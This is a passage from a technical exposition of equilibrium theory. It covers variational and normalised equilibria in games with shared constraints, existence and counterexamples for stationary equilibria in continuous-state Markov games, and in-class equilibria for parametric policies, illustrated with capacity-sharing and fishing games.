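| (⅞, ⅛) | 0.016 | 0.141 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.156 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 1 | 0.250 |

At (1, 0), player 2's own bound y ≥ 0 is also tight, so λ₂ can take any value of at least 1, but it still cannot equal λ₁.

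Counting equations and unknowns explains why there is a line of equilibria but only one variational equilibrium. With separate multipliers there are four unknowns, x, y, λ₁ and λ₂, but only three distinct equations, because both players share the constraint x + y = 1. A common multiplier reduces the unknowns to three. The modelling framework in *Solving equilibrium problems using extended mathematical programming* (2018) copies the shared constraint for each player to model a generalised Nash equilibrium, and writes it once to model a variational equilibrium.

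The table also shows that (¾, ¼) minimises the sum of the two costs. It is the point on the line x + y = 1 closest to the players' ideal point (1, ½). The equilibrium minimises the sum because each cost depends only on the player's own choice, so the gradient of the sum is the pseudo-gradient. This reasoning fails when players affect one another's payoffs directly. For example, the two sellers from the first examples earn 2/9 together at their equilibrium (⅓, ⅓), but would earn ¼ together if they sold ½ in total. In general, the function to minimise is the game's potential function, if it has one, as Wei (2020) explains in *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods*.

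### The case for a common price

A common price lets a coordinator run the shared-capacity game without knowing either player's cost function. If the coordinator charges p per unit, player 1 minimises (x − 1)² + px and asks for 1 − p/2, while player 2 asks for ½ − p/2. At p = 0 they ask for 1.5 units in total. If the coordinator repeatedly raises the price by half of the excess demand, the price rises from 0 to 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and towards ½, where demand equals capacity. To reach the allocation (0.6, 0.4), the coordinator would have to charge player 1 a price of 0.8 and player 2 a price of 0.2.

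If costs are in money, unequal prices also allow trades that benefit both players. At (0.6, 0.4), player 1 would pay up to 0.8 per unit for slightly more capacity, and player 2 would sell it for anything above 0.2 per unit. At (¾, ¼), no such trade benefits both.

Tampubolon and Boche (2019), in *Semi-Decentralized Coordinated Online Learning for Continuous Games with Coupled Constraints*, turn the pricing idea into a learning method. Each player takes a gradient step that includes the current price, and a coordinator updates the price according to how far the players are over or under the limit. No player needs to see the others' actions. Their argument uses an equivalence that holds when the shared limits are linear, the rewards are concave and Slater's condition is met. A profile then solves the variational inequality over the shared set exactly when, together with some price, it solves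 a larger inequality in which only private limits restrict the players.

Under Rosen's conditions, a variational equilibrium exists if the costs are differentiable. It is unique if F is strictly monotone, which means that (F(z) − F(z′)) · (z − z′) > 0 for any two different profiles z and z′. In the shared-capacity game, this product is twice the squared distance between the profiles. Facchinei and Kanzow warn that even the weaker condition, with ≥ in place of >, is a strong requirement. Roughly, each player must influence its own cost more than the others do. Jordan, Lin and Zampetakis (2023), in *First-Order Algorithms for Nonlinear Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, prove that when this weaker condition holds, their methods reach an error of ε with a number of gradient evaluations proportional to 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. If the product is at least a fixed positive multiple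 of the squared distance, the number is proportional to 1/√ε, again apart from logarithmic factors.

The variational equilibrium can serve as a selection rule only if one exists, and some games have generalised Nash equilibria but no variational one. Suppose player 1 maximises x and player 2 maximises 2y, subject to x + y ≤ 1, with no lower bounds. Every point on the line x + y = 1 is an equilibrium, but the players' multipliers are always 1 and 2, never equal, so none of these equilibria is variational. *On the variational equilibrium as a refinement of the generalized Nash equilibrium* (Kulkarni and Shanbhag, 2012) gives conditions under which a variational equilibrium exists whenever a generalised Nash equilibrium does. This result adds most when the allowed set is unbounded, since a bounded convex set already guarantees a variational equilibrium. An earlier conference version (Kulkarni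 and Shanbhag, 2009) links the two concepts through degree theory, which counts solutions in a way that stays constant as a problem changes continuously.

The rule can also select every equilibrium. When two players divide one unit and each player's payoff is the amount it takes, both multipliers are 1 at every split, so all the equilibria are variational. *Equilibrium Selection in Data Markets* (2020) similarly proves that, when buyers pay the same sources for data, any equilibrium that differs from a variational one only in the fixed part of the payments is also variational.

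### The objection about units

Suppose player 1's cost is 3(x − 1)² instead of (x − 1)². Player 1 ranks its options as before, so every best reply and every generalised Nash equilibrium stays the same. But λ₁ is now 6(1 − x), which equals 2x − 1 at x = ⅞, so the variational equilibrium moves from (¾, ¼) to (⅞, ⅛).

This gives players a reason to exaggerate their costs. If a coordinator relies on reported costs and player 1 triples its report, player 1's true cost falls from 0.063 to 0.016 and player 2's rises from 0.063 to 0.141.

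*Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (Hall, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) analyses the problem by asking how far different players' costs can be meaningfully compared, a question from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences. It distinguishes three levels of comparability. At the lowest, each player's cost has its own scale and zero point. At the middle level, all players share a scale, so an extra unit of cost means the same for everyone. At the highest, they also share a zero point. The variational equilibrium requires the middle level, whereas the set of generalised Nash equilibria requires none of them, since any increasing transformation of a player's cost leaves the set unchanged as long as nobody randomises.

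The argument that equal prices are fair therefore depends on what the costs measure. If they are amounts of money, they share a scale, though money may matter more to one player than to another. If they are rewards an engineer wrote separately for each robot, the scale may be arbitrary. Equal prices also do not imply equal burdens. If player 1's cost really is three times as high, then at (⅞, ⅛) the costs are 0.047 and 0.141. A planner who wanted to protect the worse-off player would choose about (0.817, 0.183), where both costs are 0.10. Hall and colleagues propose selecting equilibria this way, by optimising a stated measure of fairness over the whole set of equilibria, and give practical methods for games with one shared limit and for games with linear limits and quadratic costs.

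*Exact Penalization of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2018) notes that a variational equilibrium, in which all players have the same multiplier on the shared constraint, does not always have a clear advantage over other equilibria, though the others are harder to compute.

### Rosen's weights

Rosen's original definition allows for different scales by multiplying each player k's cost by a weight rₖ > 0. A variational equilibrium of the reweighted game is a normalised equilibrium of the original one. If λ is the shared multiplier in the reweighted game, player k's multiplier in the original units is λ/rₖ, so the weights fix the ratios between the players' multipliers.

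With weights (r, 1), the normalised equilibrium of the shared-capacity game is at x = (2r + 1)/(2r + 2). Equal weights give x = ¾, and r = 3 gives x = ⅞. As r ranges over the positive numbers, x takes every value strictly between ½ and 1, so every equilibrium except the two endpoints corresponds to some choice of weights. Weights can also correct for a change of units. If player 1's cost triples only because its units changed, giving player 1 a weight of ⅓ restores the equilibrium (¾, ¼).

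The weights only partly answer the objection. They make a hidden assumption about units explicit, but someone still has to choose them. The terminology is also somewhat confusing, because the work on autonomous racing reserves "normalised" for equal multipliers, which are only one case of Rosen's definition. *Non Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (2025) does the same, and interprets the multipliers as each party's responsibility for respecting the limit.

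With a single weight per player, the ratio between two players' multipliers is the same for every shared limit. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* instead scales each player's multiplier separately for each limit, so a car could yield on one limit but not on another. The paper calls this scaling a player's "aggressiveness". A lower multiplier on a tight limit lets a player reduce its own cost at the others' expense.

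In *Who Bears the Burden?*, Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) apply these weights to reinforcement learning. Each of N agents receives its reward minus Nλρₖ times the shared cost, where λ is a common multiplier and the shares ρₖ add up to 1. In the shared-capacity game, shares of ¼ and ¾ produce prices of ¼ and ¾, which give the equilibrium (⅞, ⅛). For convex games under regularity conditions, they prove that the equilibrium changes smoothly with the shares. As the shares change, costs at a tight limit stay exactly at their budgets, but the sum of the agents' returns may change.

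Their method adjusts the shares during training to raise that sum. They tested it on energy use in 3 buildings, an inventory network with 400 agents, a harvesting game with 7 agents and a driving task with 4, using six training seeds for driving and three for each of the other tasks. It had the highest average total return in all four tasks, up to 29% higher than equal shares and separately learned multipliers.

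These gains do not show that unequal shares select a better equilibrium, because the agents used neural networks and trained for a limited time. In a convex game where each agent's return depends only on its own policy, equal shares already maximise the sum of returns, as (¾, ¼) does in the shared-capacity game. Any real gain over equal shares must therefore come from agents' effects on one another's returns, non-convexity or unfinished training. Adding up returns also assumes a common scale, so the objection about units applies to this method too.

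### Small changes in costs and limits

Estimated costs and limits are never exact, so it matters how far an equilibrium moves when they change slightly. *Stability of Lagrangian Generalized Nash Equilibriums* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) characterises when an equal-price equilibrium is stable. It is stable if, after any small enough change, there is exactly one new pair of equal-price equilibrium and price near the old pair, and the distance between the two pairs is at most a constant times the size of the change.

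If every tight limit has a positive multiplier, the equilibrium is stable exactly when the matrix combining the slopes of the players' first-order conditions with the gradients of the tight limits is invertible. For the shared-capacity game at (¾, ¼), the matrix has rows (2, 0, −1), (0, 2, −1) and (1, 1, 0). Its determinant is 4, so the equilibrium is stable. If the capacity rises from 1 to 1.1, the equilibrium moves to (0.8, 0.3) and the price falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

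With separate multipliers, the corresponding matrix has rows (2, 0, −1, −1), (0, 2, −1, −1), (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Its last two columns are identical, so it is not invertible. Stability can fail badly. For example, suppose player 1 believes the capacity is 1 and player 2 believes it is 1.01. The two limits cannot both be tight, and the only equilibrium is (½, ½). If the beliefs are swapped, the only equilibrium is (1, 0), so an error of 0.01 determines which player gets its ideal amount.

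The stability result for a common price does not cover this case, because it assumes that everyone still faces the same limit after the change. That assumption is natural if a coordinator measures the total and broadcasts a price, but doubtful if each learner estimates the limit from its own samples.

Tang and Zhang also give a sufficient condition that does not require convex costs. The gradients of the tight limits must be linearly independent, and the matrix of slopes must satisfy a positivity condition along directions that keep to those limits. If both hold, the profile is stable, but the theorem guarantees only a local equilibrium.

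### The other meaning of "variational"

In work on learning and control, "variational" may instead refer to the calculus of variations, which finds the best function by examining how small changes to the whole function affect an objective. A player's policy is a function of the state, so one can look for an equilibrium by varying each player's entire policy while holding the others' policies fixed. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues use "variational approach" in this sense for earlier analyses of Markov games. This search yields an equilibrium over all policies, but it does not require the players' prices to be equal.

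Suppose the capacity s in the shared-capacity game varies at random between ½ and 1, the players observe it before each choice, and their choices do not affect its later values. If player 2 always takes ½ and player 1 takes the remaining s − ½, neither player can gain by switching to any other function of s, so this is an equilibrium over all policies. Player 1's price is 3 − 2s and player 2's is zero. If player 1 instead takes s/2 + ¼ and player 2 takes s/2 − ¼, this is also an equilibrium over all policies, but both players face the price 1.5 − s, so it is variational in the equal-price sense too.

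Equal prices do not imply an equilibrium over all policies either. If the players may choose only the slope and intercept of a linear rule, an algorithm can solve the variational inequality for those parameters, but a player could still gain by switching to a nonlinear rule.

*Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems and Variational Inequalities in Lebesgue Spaces* (2020) studies players who choose functions of time, and uses variational inequalities with Rosen-type weights that may also change over time. The weights determine how the players' multipliers are related at equilibrium, so one player could have the larger multiplier on a shared limit early on and another could have it later.

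## Whether an equilibrium exists when the state is continuous

The existence theorems for single-step games apply to choices that are finite lists of numbers. In a Markov game with ten states, a policy is still a finite list of numbers, and much the same fixed-point proof works. If the state is a battery level between 0 and 1, a policy is a function on that whole interval, and some otherwise well-behaved games have no equilibrium in stationary policies.

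### Fink's proof for finitely many states

Fink (1964) proved in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* that every discounted Markov game with finitely many players, states and actions has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies if the players may randomise. Like Debreu's, his proof applies Kakutani's theorem to the players' best replies.

When the other players' policies are fixed, player k faces an ordinary control problem. The value of a state is then the highest achievable sum of the current reward and the discounted expected value of the next state. Updating any two guesses at the values with this rule shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size, where γ is the discount factor, so exactly one set of values satisfies the rule. If two actions are both optimal in a state, any random mixture of them is too, so the set of best replies is convex.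 With finitely many states, the set of policies is also closed and bounded, and a limit of best replies is a best reply.

Fink adds that the argument still works if the players must choose from a fixed closed and convex subset of policies. This covers a cap on how often a player uses an action in a given state, but not a limit that depends on the other players' policies.

### What breaks on a continuum

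With a continuum of states, how to define convergence of policies is no longer obvious. Fink's proof requires every sequence of policies to have a convergent subsequence and limits to preserve best replies. Saldi and colleagues identify the lack of a notion of convergence (a topology) with both properties as the main obstacle to extending the proof.

In a small game that shows the conflict, the state at each step is a new random number between 0 and 1, and two players each choose A, B or a safe action. The safe action gives a reward of 0.75. A and B give a reward of 1 if the other player makes the same choice and 0 otherwise. Policy n divides the interval into 2ⁿ equal strips and plays A and B on alternate strips. If both players use policy n, they always match, so each player's policy is a best reply to the other's.

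As n grows, the action at almost every state keeps switching between A and B, so no subsequence of these policies converges state by state. If only averages over intervals of states have to converge, the policies do have a limit, in which each player plays A and B with probability ½ in every state. But two players who do this independently match only half the time, and each would prefer the safe 0.75 to an average of 0.5, so the limit of the best replies is not a best reply. *On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games* (Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2022) uses rapidly alternating functions of the same kind to show that players' costs can jump in the limit.

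Another approach is to search over values instead of policies. Assigning each state a value for each player defines a single-step game in every state, and the aim is to find values that are equilibrium payoffs of the games they define. Kakutani's theorem does not apply to this search because it requires convex sets, and the set of equilibrium payoffs may not be convex. For example, suppose two players get 2 and 1 if both choose A, 1 and 2 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. Then (2, 1) and (1, 2) are equilibrium payoffs, but their midpoint (1.5, 1.5) is not.

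### Levy's game of matching and mismatching

Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, constructed a game with no stationary equilibrium, so these obstacles are not just weaknesses of the proofs.

The state contains an infinite sequence of entries, each +1 or −1, and every step of play deletes the first entry. The players take turns, and the one whose turn it is chooses L or R:

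- If the first entry is +1, R ends the game and pays 0.3. L continues the game and earns a reward worth 1 today if the next player chooses L.
- If the first entry is −1, L ends the game and pays 0.7. R continues the game and earns the same reward if the next player chooses L.

A player who expects the next player to make a definite choice wants to copy it when the entry is +1 and do the opposite when it is −1. Levy uses enough players that a player's own next turn is too far away to matter. The number needed depends on the discount factor.

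Levy proves that if this game had a stationary equilibrium, the players would choose almost without randomising, except in a set of states with probability zero. Each choice depends on the next one, so flipping any entry in the sequence, however far along, would flip the choice at the start.

No usable policy has this property. Flipping the first entry turns L into R, so a player would have to choose L with probability ½. But swapping two entries changes either none or two of them, so the choice stays the same. By the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, an event that depends on independent random entries and is unchanged by all such swaps has probability 0 or 1. A policy could have the property only if its probability of L were undefined, and then the expected returns would be undefined too.

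For small ε, the game also has no stationary ε-equilibrium, meaning no single stationary profile that is an ε-equilibrium from every starting state. This remains true after small changes to the rewards, transitions and discount factor. Each starting state does have its own stationary equilibrium, because the game can reach only countably many states from it, and games with countably many states have stationary equilibria.

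Levy also notes that an equilibrium exists if the players have memory. The first player plans to choose L. Each later player plans the same choice as the previous player if the entry just deleted was +1, and the opposite choice if it was −1. This requires memory because the state no longer contains the deleted entries.

### A counterexample with random transitions

Levy's first example has deterministic transitions, but many economic models assume noisy ones. A common assumption is absolute continuity, which means that any set of states with probability zero under one fixed distribution also has probability zero of containing the next state, whatever the players do. Levy's paper included a second example that met this assumption, but McLennan found an error in it. *Corrigendum to “Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium”* (Levy and McLennan, 2015) replaces it with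 an eight-player game with states between 0 and 1 and no stationary equilibrium for any discount factor.

From state t, the game either moves to a random state between t and 1 or jumps to state 1, where all payoffs are zero from then on. The argument uses the expected returns of two players, C and D. Let W(t) be the pair of these returns, each added up over all states to the right of t. The other players' incentives make the current payoffs of C and D run opposite to W(t), so a player who would gain in later states loses now.

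W is zero at t = 1. As t decreases from 1, every added payoff pulls W back towards zero, so W would have to remain zero. This is impossible, because in every state before 1 at least one of C and D gets a nonzero payoff.

This last property comes from a small game between two other players, A and B, which has a connected chain of equilibria. Along the chain, the small game's payoffs to C and D move from (−1, 1) to (1, 1), then to (1, −1) and (−1, −1), following three sides of a square without touching (0, 0). The construction would fail with one player in place of C and D, because a path from −1 to 1 has to cross 0.

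Two more players, E and F, perturb the small game to select the corner that opposes W. The argument could fail if E and F were indifferent and randomised, so Levy and McLennan make their indifference thresholds vary with t as erratically as a path of Brownian motion. W varies too smoothly to match these thresholds, except on a set of states with probability zero.

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak extend the counterexample to games with limits on expected totals. If every player has a constraint cost of 0 and a budget of 1, the game is formally constrained, but every strategy meets the limits. Constrained games usually require equilibrium only on average over a distribution of starting states. Under absolute continuity with respect to that distribution, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak prove that any equilibrium on average can be made an equilibrium from every state by changing the strategies on a set of states with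 probability zero. The Levy–McLennan game therefore has no stationary equilibrium on average either.

### Conditions under which an equilibrium exists

One remedy is to restrict how the players interact. In games with additive rewards and transitions, each reward is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action, and the distribution of the next state splits in the same way. For example, a coin toss might decide whose action determines the next state. A player's best action then does not depend on the others' current actions, so the game cannot reward players for matching each other. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak report that Himmelberg and colleagues proved that such games have a stationary equilibrium, and that Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau extended the result to games with budgets. The fishing game is not in this class, because the next stock depends on the combined catch.

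In *A constructive study of Markov equilibria in stochastic games with strategic complementarities*, Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2014) prove that a stationary equilibrium exists in games where a player has more reason to raise its action when the others raise theirs. They compute the least and greatest equilibria by successive approximation.

Another remedy is to allow policies that are not independent or not stationary. If all the players see the same coin toss before they act, they can use it to choose between the equilibria with payoffs (2, 1) and (1, 2), for an average payoff of (1.5, 1.5). This restores the missing convexity, and Levy reports that a stationary equilibrium with such correlated play exists under absolute continuity. Saldi and colleagues report that equilibria in policies with memory exist under mild conditions. They also cite a theorem by Rieder for games with a fixed last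 step, where the players can work backwards and use policies that depend on the time and the state.

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak prove that a weak correlated equilibrium exists, even with budgets. In such an equilibrium, a device draws all players' actions jointly, and each player decides before seeing the draw whether to accept it or play independently. A player who accepts cannot change its action afterwards. In the game with strips, the joint play of the two alternating policies converges to "both A" or "both B" with probability ½ each. A player who accepts this draw earns 1, and one who refuses earns at most 0.75, so this limit is a weak correlated equilibrium, although it was not an equilibrium as independent play.

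### Building an approximate equilibrium from a finite game

Another option is to accept a small best-response gap. Saldi and colleagues do so with an explicit construction. They assume that the states and actions form compact sets (closed and bounded, in the case of lists of real numbers), that the rewards are continuous, and that the transitions satisfy a condition called setwise continuity. The construction runs as follows:

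1. Choose a small distance δ and finitely many grid states, so that every state lies within δ of one of them. Assign each state to its nearest grid state, which divides the states into cells. Choose a grid of actions for each player in the same way.
2. Make each cell a single state of a new game. Its rewards are averages over the cell, and so are its probabilities of moving to each other cell.
3. Take a stationary equilibrium of this finite game, which exists by Fink's theorem.
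4. Return to the original game. In every state, let each player use the action, or the random mixture of actions, that the equilibrium prescribes for that state's cell.

As δ goes to zero, the gap between a player's payoff under this profile and its payoff from the best deviation in the original game shrinks to zero. So for any starting state and any ε > 0, a fine enough grid gives an ε-equilibrium from that state.

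The two sellers from the first examples illustrate the construction if demand varies. At each step, demand x is a fresh random number between 1 and 2, and the price is x − w₁ − w₂. In the exact equilibrium, each seller sells x/3. Suppose we divide demand into four cells of width ¼ and restrict quantities to multiples of 1/24 between 0 and 1. Average demand in a cell is its midpoint m, and in one equilibrium of the finite game each seller sells m/3. Under the resulting policy, each seller sells 0.375, 0.458, 0.542 or 0.625, depending on the cell.

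A seller could gain (x − m)²/4 by deviating from this policy at demand x. This gain is at most 0.0039 in any one step and 0.0013 on average. With γ = 0.9, the gap is at most 0.0039 + 9 × 0.0013 ≈ 0.016, while each seller's return is about 2.6. Eight cells, with quantities in multiples of 1/48, would cut the gap to a quarter.

The Levy–McLennan game also meets the conditions of the theorem, so it has a stationary ε-equilibrium from any starting state for every ε > 0, although it has no exact stationary equilibrium. For unconstrained games, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak prove a version in which the same profile is an ε-equilibrium from every starting state. Their theorem requires the transitions to have a density that varies continuously with the actions, but it does not require continuity in the state. Their proof uses countably many cells and shows that suitable cells exist, but it does not give a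 grid.

### Why general-sum games need setwise continuity

Transitions are weakly continuous if a small change in the current state or actions causes only a small change in the average of any continuous function of the next state. They are setwise continuous if the same holds for every bounded measurable function, including functions with jumps.

The fishing game is weakly but not setwise continuous. With α = ½, if the countries leave 0.36 in the sea, the next stock is exactly 0.6. If they leave slightly less, the next stock is just below 0.6, so the probability of a stock of at least 0.6 drops from 1 to 0. Suppose country 2 fishes heavily whenever the stock is at least 0.6. Country 1 may then want to leave as much as possible without reaching 0.36, but there is no largest amount below 0.36. If the fish bred randomly, with a smooth density, a slightly larger catch would change the probability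 of reaching 0.6 only slightly.

In a team, where all players have the same reward, these jumps do not affect the value of a state. That value is the highest common return, and recomputing it from a continuous guess produces another continuous function, so the true value is also continuous. The same argument applies to the return that a player can guarantee in a zero-sum game, so weak continuity is enough in both cases.

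A general-sum game may have several equilibria in the same state with different payoffs, such as (2, 1) and (1, 2). The players can switch from one to the other when the state crosses some threshold, and the value of the state jumps there. Under setwise continuity, the average of such a value still changes continuously with the actions. The guarantee is nevertheless weaker than for zero-sum games and teams. With compact states, one grid is fine enough for all starting states in those two classes, while in general-sum games the grid needed may depend on the starting state.

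### Budgets and approximate equilibria

Even with finitely many states, Fink's proof does not directly cover a budget on an expected total. The proof chooses the best action state by state, but how much of the budget a player can use in one state depends on how much it uses in the others. *Constrained discounted stochastic games* (Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2021) therefore searches over occupation measures, which record the discounted share of time that the game spends in each state with each action. Once the other players' policies are fixed, a player's return and total costs are linear in its occupation measure, so the measures that meet its budgets form a convex set.

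For countably many states, they prove that a stationary equilibrium exists if costs are bounded and both costs and transition probabilities vary continuously with the actions. They also assume a Slater condition, meaning that for any stationary policies the other players use, each player has a policy that stays strictly below all its budgets.

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak group the continuous states into countably many cells in which costs and transitions hardly vary, make the costs and transitions constant on each cell, and apply the theorem for countable states. For every ε > 0, this gives a stationary profile that exceeds each budget by at most ε and in which no player can gain more than ε by switching to a policy that respects its budgets exactly.

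The overshoot arises because the simplified game makes costs and transitions constant on each cell, which changes every total cost by up to ε/2. A policy that just meets a budget in the real game may therefore exceed it in the simplified one, so Jaśkiewicz and Nowak loosen the simplified game's budgets by ε/2. With a budget of 1 and ε = 0.02, an equilibrium of the simplified game may have a total cost of 1.01, which may become 1.02 in the real game. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak leave open whether there is an ε-equilibrium that fully meets the original budgets, because policies that are constant on cells need not meet them.

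Tightening the budgets instead does not always work, even under the Slater condition, because how far a player can stay below a budget may depend on the other players' policies. Those policies change as the cells shrink, so this margin might shrink as fast as the error.

Tightening works if every player always has at least some fixed room ζ. Suppose every budget is tightened by e, the largest error in any total. An equilibrium of the simplified game then respects the real budgets. For any deviation allowed in the real game, a player could instead choose at random before play starts, using the policy with room ζ with probability 2e/ζ and the deviation otherwise. This mixture stays at least 2e below the real budgets, so it is allowed in the tightened game, where it cannot be profitable. Its payoff differs from the deviation's by at most an amount proportional to e/ζ, so the deviation can gain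 very little when the cells are small.

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak assume this fixed margin in their theorem on weak correlated equilibria, and they show that with two players it follows from the ordinary Slater condition. An ε-equilibrium that stays within the budgets therefore exists in those cases. The question remains open for three or more players without a fixed margin.

These theorems do not cover games that limit the players' combined actions at each step, such as the fishing game. Saldi and colleagues, and Jaśkiewicz and Nowak in their work on general state spaces, assume that each player's set of available actions is the same in every state, whatever the other players do.

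### Policies described by finitely many numbers

The policies that Saldi and colleagues construct are constant on each cell, so a finite list of numbers describes them. With k cells and h grid actions, a player's policy consists of k probability distributions, each with h − 1 free numbers. Each seller's policy therefore has 4 × 24 = 96 free numbers, although four are enough to describe it at their equilibrium because neither seller randomises.

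Like a grid of actions, a grid of states grows quickly with dimension. Dividing each of ten state components into ten intervals makes 10¹⁰ cells. The theorem also gives no formula for how fine the grid must be to reach a given ε. In practice, learning methods use far smaller families of policies, which may not contain any profile this close to an equilibrium over all policies.

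## What changes when policies come from a parametric class

When policies come from a parametric class, each player chooses a finite list of numbers, as in a single-step game. But an equilibrium found this way only means that no player can gain by switching to another policy in the class.

### In-class equilibrium

Let Wₖ be the set of parameters that player k may use. Each wₖ in Wₖ gives one policy, and together these policies form player k's parametric class. A parameter profile w* is an in-class equilibrium if it respects the limits and, for every player k,

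Jₖ(wₖ, w*₋ₖ) ≤ Jₖ(w*) for every wₖ in Wₖ that is allowed against w*₋ₖ.

An equilibrium over all policies requires the same inequality to hold for every allowed policy, whether or not it is in the class. The term "in-class" comes from *Symmetric (Optimistic) Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-agent Learning with Parameter Convergence* (Pattathil, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2022). Bowling and Veloso (2011) use the term "restricted equilibrium" in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues define a version for shared limits, in which a deviation counts only if it keeps the states and actions within every limit at every step.

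If an equilibrium over all policies lies in the players' classes, it is also an in-class equilibrium, because each player has fewer possible deviations within its class. But an in-class equilibrium need not be an equilibrium over all policies, as the fishing game will show.

The starting state matters more when policies come from a parametric class. Suppose a player must use the same action in two states, and the best action is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Then no single action is best from both starting states. Bowling and Veloso therefore fix one starting state, whereas Valcarcel Macua and colleagues require the inequality to hold from every starting state. A small class can easily make that impossible.

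### A bound on the gap

Suppose that, whatever policies the others choose from their classes, each player's best allowed in-class reply earns within δ of its best allowed reply of any kind. Then every in-class equilibrium is a δ-equilibrium over all policies. To prove this, take any allowed policy πₖ′ of player k:

Jₖ(πₖ′, w*₋ₖ) ≤ (best return of any allowed policy against w*₋ₖ) ≤ (best in-class return against w*₋ₖ) + δ = Jₖ(w*) + δ.

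The last step holds because w*ₖ is a best reply within agent k's class. The proof uses the premise only at w*, but we don't know w* in advance, so we usually have to establish the premise for all policies in the other agents' classes.

The premise is about returns, so a class may not satisfy it even if it contains a close approximation to every policy. For example, against the rival who fishes heavily once the stock reaches 0.6, a tiny error in one's own catch can greatly reduce one's return.

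Shared limits make the premise harder to meet, because the in-class reply must also satisfy them. Suppose a new capacity s is drawn between 0 and 1 at each step, player 2 takes s − s², and player 1 earns whatever it takes of the remaining s². Player 1's best reply is to take all of it, for an average of ⅓ per step. The linear rule s − ⅛ is always within ⅛ of s², but it isn't allowed because it takes too much at middling values of s and a negative amount near zero. An allowed linear rule must take nothing at s = 0, so it has the form ws, and ws exceeds s² for small positive s unless w = 0. The best allowed linear reply earns nothing, so the shortfall is the full ⅓ per step. If the class had contained a reply with a fixed amount of slack at every s, averaging the two rules could have satisfied the limit with a modest loss of reward, but no reply can have slack at s = 0, where no capacity remains.

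### The fishing game with linear policies

Let two countries each catch a fixed fraction of the stock, w₁x and w₂x, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Taking logarithms of the stock equation gives

log xₜ₊₁ = ½ log xₜ + ½ log(1 − w₁ − w₂).

Adding up the discounted rewards then gives country 1's return from a starting stock x₀:

J₁ = 10 log w₁ + 8.18 log(1 − w₁ − w₂) + 1.82 log x₀.

The 10 is 1/(1 − γ), the 1.82 is 1/(1 − αγ), and the 8.18 is αγ/((1 − γ)(1 − αγ)). Setting the derivative with respect to w₁ to zero gives country 1's best linear reply, w₁ = 0.55(1 − w₂). Country 2's best reply is w₂ = 0.55(1 − w₁), and the only solution to both equations is w₁ = w₂ = 0.55/1.55 ≈ 0.355. For N countries, Valcarcel Macua and colleagues obtain w = (1 − αγ)/(αγ + N(1 − αγ)).

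In the equilibrium, the countries together catch 71% of the stock each season, compared with 55% if they maximised the sum of their returns. The stock settles at 0.29 in the equilibrium and at 0.45 under joint optimisation. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues mistakenly remark that it tends to zero because there is no reason to save fish.

No nonlinear policy does better against a linear one. To see this, guess that the best return country 1 can get from a stock x is V(x) = 1.82 log x + B for some constant B. Country 1 then chooses its catch c to maximise

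log c + 0.9 V(next stock) = log c + 0.82 log((1 − w₂)x − c) + a constant.

The maximum is at c = 0.55(1 − w₂)x, which is linear in x. The maximised value is again 1.82 log x plus a constant, so the guess is consistent with the right B. For any policy, today's reward plus 0.9 times V at the next stock is at most V(x). Adding these inequalities over time shows that no policy can return more than V(x₀), as long as 0.9ᵀ V(x_T) goes to zero as T grows. That term fails to vanish only if the stock collapses extremely fast, and then the country's return is −∞.

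The class of all linear rules therefore has δ = 0 in this game, and from any positive stock its in-class equilibrium is also an equilibrium over all policies. Older analyses found the same policies by deriving optimality conditions for general functions and guessing a form that satisfies them. As Valcarcel Macua and colleagues point out, that method yields no equilibrium if the guess is wrong, whereas one can fix a class first and look for an in-class equilibrium even if the class contains no exact equilibrium.

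Now suppose the class only allows w up to 0.3. If its rival plays 0.3, a country's return increases with w until w = 0.385, so its best choice in the class is 0.3. Both countries playing 0.3 is therefore an equilibrium within the class. Without the cap, a country could switch to 0.385 and gain 10 log(0.385/0.3) + 8.18 log(0.315/0.4) ≈ 0.54, which is the best-response gap over all policies.

| Each country's w | Return to each, from a stock of 1 | Best reply | Gain from switching to it |
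|---|---|---|---|
| 0.275 (joint optimum) | −19.44 | 0.399 | 1.08 |
| 0.3 (cap) | −19.54 | 0.385 | 0.54 |
| 0.355 (equilibrium) | −20.48 | 0.355 | 0 |

### Whether a more expressive class helps

A more expressive policy class does not always approximate an equilibrium more accurately, even in the fishing game. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues expect that it will, and they loosely describe the in-class equilibrium as a projection of an exact one onto the class. Raising both caps from 0.3 to 0.355 fits this expectation, since it shrinks the gap to zero.

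Suppose country 2 is capped at 0.3 and country 1 may only use w₁ ≥ 0.4. The in-class equilibrium is (0.4, 0.3). Country 2 could gain 0.09 by leaving its class and country 1 could gain 0.02, so the gap is 0.09. If country 1 may instead use any linear rule, it moves to 0.385. Because country 1 now fishes less, country 2 could gain 0.14 by exceeding its cap, so enlarging country 1's class has raised the gap from 0.09 to 0.14.

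The bound explains why, since enlarging country 1's class adds policies that country 2 must be able to respond to. When w₁ is at least 0.4, country 2 never loses more than 0.09 because of the cap. When w₁ can be close to 0, country 2 would like to catch 55% of the stock, and it loses up to 2.45 because of the cap. So δ rises from 0.09 to 2.45, although country 2's own class has not changed.

For the gap to vanish, the shortfall must shrink against every policy in the growing classes, including the newly added ones. The standard approximation theorems for neural networks do not ensure this, because they concern a fixed target function, while here the best reply changes with the rival's policy. A small gap also does not guarantee that an exact equilibrium is nearby, as the Levy–McLennan game shows.

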